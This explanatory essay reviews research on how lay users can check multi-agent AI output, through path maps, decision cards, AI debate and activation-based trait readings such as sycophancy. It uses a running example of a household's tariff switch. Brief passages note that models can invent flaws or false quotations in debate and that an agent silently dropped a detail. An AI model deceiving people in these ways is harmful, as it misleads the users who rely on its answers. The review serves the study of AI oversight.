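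There is less evidence that seeing several agents overloads people. In the experiment by Rapp and colleagues, average workload was 9.5 out of 20, and more detail did not increase it significantly. In the interviews, however, some participants said the detailed text confused them, including one who couldn't tell whether it was the explanation or the answer. Others said they ignored it. Workload ratings may have stayed similar partly because people skipped what they didn't want to read. One participant was "totally confused" at first by receiving four or five responses instead of one, but soon got used to it.

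Five agents are also fairly easy to show on one screen. Rapp and colleagues expect recognisable figures to be much harder to design for larger teams, and even four of their first ten figures were ambiguous. Larger systems will probably have to group agents or hide most of them, which could conceal the one that made the mistake.

How designers arrange the agents' contributions may matter as much as how many they show. *Perspectra* (2025) presents a forum in which people developing research ideas choose AI experts and follow their arguments in separate threads. A later version of the paper describes a mind map of the agents' posts and the reasons behind them. Participants revised their research proposals more often with the forum than with an ordinary group chat. This suggests they engaged more with what the agents wrote, although more revisions don't necessarily make a better proposal.

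*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* is about people who supervise agents' plans while the agents work. It describes a trade-off between effort, control and risk that determines when supervision is worthwhile. The household faces a similar trade-off when it reads the advice. Following the wrong advice would cost it 60 euros a year, which justifies checking one line of the price sheet but probably not studying the work of five agents.

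## Showing counter-arguments, hidden choices and alternatives

A log, trace or diagram gives only the system's own account of its work. Some newer displays also include something to compare it with, such as an argument for the opposite answer, a list of choices the agent made without asking, or the results other approaches would have produced. These might help a household with only two minutes to check the work find a weak point it would not have thought to look for.

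### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The argument for such displays starts from Fok and Weld's (2023) claim, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. For a single decision, they think this matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. Their main example is a large maze, where finding a path takes a long search but anyone can follow a drawn line from entrance to exit and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting the phrases that led a system to call a film review positive is less useful, because the reader still has to read the whole review to check the answer.

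Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments on AI advice. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true without the explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known.

The same reasoning supports showing alternatives. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't reveal whether another is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help people and that showing only the path to the recommended exit would not, but they did not test this.

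In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects people's reliance on it. In five experiments, 731 lay crowd workers solved mazes with a single simulated AI, which was usually set to suggest the right exit 80% of the time. Highlighting the AI's path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, but it reduced this overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help at any size. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit.

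These results suggest that overreliance is partly a reasonable response to the effort of checking. But the researchers designed the mazes so that every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly went through a wall. The calculating agent's log in the tariff run has no such visible flaw, so it would not make the mistake any easier to find.

### Effort, false balance and misplaced doubt

Weighing more material also takes more work. Fok and Weld acknowledge that systems which present evidence for and against several options may improve accuracy but reduce speed and satisfaction. The maze experiments suggest that people will go back to accepting the answer if the work becomes too much.

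Another objection is that giving two answers equal space makes them look equally likely. Some questions have no serious argument on the other side, and a model told to find one may invent it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes describe problems that do not exist. Readers may also reject a right answer because they find a real flaw in the reasoning behind it.

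The harm depends on how often the system is right. If it is right nine times out of ten, and rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, then rejecting one percentage point more of the right answers cancels the benefit of rejecting nine points more of the wrong ones. The harm does not always occur. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read arguments for and against an answer accepted slightly more right answers than people who saw only the answer.

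### One analysis or several

An agent often has to make assumptions that its user never thought about. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The teacher checks the agent's steps against the website and finds them correct. But the agent has assumed that all the children live in the state, and the teacher has to pay a surcharge on arrival. An agentic path map would show the other prices the agent could have reached and the choice that leads to each.

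The researchers tested the idea with 48 novice analysts who knew some statistics and were recruited mainly through a university. Each considered two questions, including whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. A single data-analysis agent had run nine defensible analyses of each question, with results ranging from positive to negative. For one question, participants saw only the analysis with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw either all nine analyses or just those with the lowest, median and highest results.

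Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing the results, which allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final belief − prior belief) ÷ (advice − prior belief)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose the household expects to save 40 euros a year, reads that it will save 160, and then expects to save 130. The weight is (130 − 40) ÷ (160 − 40), or 0.75. If a display of other possible results had led it to expect only 80 euros, the weight would have been 40 ÷ 120, or about 0.33.

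When participants saw several analyses, the researchers counted the extreme result that participants had moved towards as the advice. Participants gave this advice 0.28 less weight on average than advice from a single analysis. The table gives this and the other effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Several analyses instead of one | Nine analyses instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.63 | −0.20 |
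| Distance of final belief from the median result | −0.38 | −0.24 |
| Time spent reading | +0.96 | +0.18 |
| Effort due to the complexity of the task | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Effort due to the presentation | +0.31 | +0.08 |
| Effort that helps learning | +0.17 | −0.14 |

Participants spent over two minutes longer on several analyses than on one, which is more time than the household has. Seeing several analyses clearly affected weight, time and task complexity, but the other effects in that column are less certain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that three analyses may be a good compromise. This is plausible, but every difference between three and nine analyses could be due to chance.

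A lower weight of advice can make an estimate less accurate. If the household would save 160 euros, a weight of 0.75 leaves its estimate 30 euros too low, and a weight of 0.33 leaves it 80 euros too low. In the experiment, the single analysis always had an extreme result, so giving it less weight counted as an improvement. An agent that chose the median analysis would have misled people less. Some participants may also have ended up near the median without understanding the analyses better, since five said they had used the median result as their anchor.

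The experiment gives better evidence that people need help thinking of alternatives. When the researchers asked the 48 participants what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative variable or statistical model.

For the household, a path map could vary both its consumption and the meaning of "standing charge 20 euros":

| Consumption a year | Charge read as yearly | Charge read as monthly |
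|---|---|---|
| 2,000 kWh | Saves 100 euros | Loses 120 euros |
| 3,000 kWh | Saves 160 euros | Loses 60 euros |
| 5,000 kWh | Saves 280 euros | Saves 60 euros |

Anyone who saw the whole table would want to know which column was right. But if the system treated only consumption as uncertain, it would show just the middle column. All three results in that column favour switching, so the wrong advice would look more reliable than it did without the map.

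### Choices the agent made unasked

A display can list the assumptions and let the user decide which ones matter, instead of calculating every alternative. Sidecar, described in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), does this while the agent is still working. The team designed it after interviewing 12 practitioners at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten often watched an agent work to catch its errors, but most found the traces hard to understand. One practitioner without a technical background said, "I basically trust it."

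Sidecar is a chat panel beside the main agent's conversation. A second model reads that conversation and the agent's reasoning trace and unfinished output, then produces two kinds of card. Decision cards list choices the agent made that the user's request left open, and explore cards suggest directions the work could take. Each card links to its evidence, such as a passage of the trace or a piece of code.

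For the tariff run, a decision card might read:

> Decision to review: The calculation assumes you will keep using 3,000 kWh a year.  
> Evidence: This figure comes from last year's bill. Your question did not mention future consumption.

The household could read this in seconds and knows better than any agent whether it is about to buy an electric car. If it then asked how much the assumption matters, the system would reply "hardly at all" because of the misread charge, and the card would leave the household reassured about wrong advice.

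Sidecar could easily miss the lost "a month". The research agent dropped the two words from a message, probably without treating this as a decision, rather than settling a question that the household had left open. To notice the omission, the second model would have to compare the message with the price sheet, which it might not have if it could read only the orchestrator's conversation. It would have a better chance if the calculating agent had written that it was treating an unstated period as a year, because a card could show that choice.

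Pu and colleagues evaluated Sidecar with 16 practitioners from a large technology company who had experience with agents. Each did two tasks with one main agent, either building small web tools or making video clips, and had Sidecar for only one of them. Participants spent 13% of the waiting time away from the agent's tab with Sidecar and 35% without it. With Sidecar, they also agreed more strongly that they had considered alternatives they would not have thought of alone (a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 4). Six said the panel had helped them find an unwanted decision while the agent was still working.

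Median mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking but also had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One designer with no coding background received cards about the choice of algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent. She would have preferred to know where the spacing and fonts came from. A card is therefore useful only if it is about a choice the reader cares about and can judge.

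The tasks had no right answers, so the study couldn't test whether the cards helped people reject wrong ones. It also didn't count the important decisions missing from the cards.

### Two models arguing before a judge

A more demanding approach is to have a second model argue against the answer. In a debate, two models defend different answers and a judge, who is usually less informed, picks one. Researchers have studied debate mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. They often compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong.

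In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models debated questions about a short story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and 60% with no help. Selecting the most persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. This suggests that a persuasive model is less likely to mislead a judge when another model argues against it.

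The human judges did not know the stories, but they were not typical lay users, because the researchers trained 30 people and kept the 21 who performed best on measures such as agreement with other judges. The judges could also trust certain quotations because software had checked them against the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without such checks, a model defending the wrong answer could invent a different story.

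A debate about switching tariffs would depend on the same condition. If the model arguing against switching had the price sheet, it could quote "20 euros a month", and its opponent would have no good reply. If both models had only the research agent's message, neither could quote those words, because the message omits them.

Debate has also failed to help in several cases reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

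More recent results with human judges moderately favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging factual claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and less often after hearing a single adviser.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 non-experts across five experiments to judge discussions of little-known scientific and technical topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each, and each judge chose between the statements before and after the discussion. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

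| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then judged a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Heard a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and voted as a group, with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first and last rows were statistically significant, but individual judges only went from worse than guessing, which would give 50%, to slightly better. The percentages in the first row are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the final figure a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 68%. The judges who read a debate also started out less accurate than those who heard a single adviser, and the difference in final accuracy between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that debate can move people away from false beliefs, but weaker evidence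 that a lay reader can rely on it to find the right answer.

A company might prefer to have a reviewing agent judge the debate and spare the user the effort. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not statistically significant. In the 2025 study, however, AI judges did about as well as people after a debate, or better when the researchers gave them human personas. Developers would have to test their own reviewing agent before relying on it.

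### Readings from inside the model

Logs, cards and debates are all text that models write. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) instead showed users readings taken from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The study used a single chatbot based on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B and measured six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

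To find the direction that represents a trait, the researchers had the model answer questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, v. During a conversation, they took the activations a at the end of the user's message, just before the model replied, and calculated

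score = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

The score is how far the model's internal state extends in the direction of the trait, as a multiple of v. Karny and colleagues rescaled the scores and displayed them as a circular chart. In an experiment with 246 lay users, one group saw this chart for the chatbot's initial instructions only, a second saw it change after every message, along with a history of each trait, and a third saw no scores. After chatting for ten minutes, everyone rated the chatbot on the six traits.

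Participants who saw either display gave ratings closer to the model's average scores than those who saw none (by 0.36 standard deviations). The changing display also worked better than the fixed one (0.32). Only participants without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, even though their ratings were less accurate.

The main weakness of this test is that participants' ratings were marked against the same scores the display had shown them. Someone who copied the chart from memory would have done well even if the chart was wrong. One participant ignored the display, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. The researchers count this as a large error because the empathy score was negative throughout. But the replies did read as supportive, and the study doesn't establish that the score was a better guide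 to the chatbot's empathy than the text.

The scores have some independent support. When the researchers instructed the model to show a trait at levels from 1 to 10, the scores followed those levels closely, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait. This is good evidence that the scores respond to instructions, but gradual drift in a conversation may be harder to measure.

Such a display needs access to the model's activations, so outside developers could not build one for a closed model. It also measures traits, not whether an answer is true. A multi-agent system could perhaps show how uncertain each agent was about the price, but this experiment did not test anything similar. In the tariff run, such a reading might show that the calculating agent was unsure what period the charge covered, but the household could only learn from the price sheet that the period was a month.
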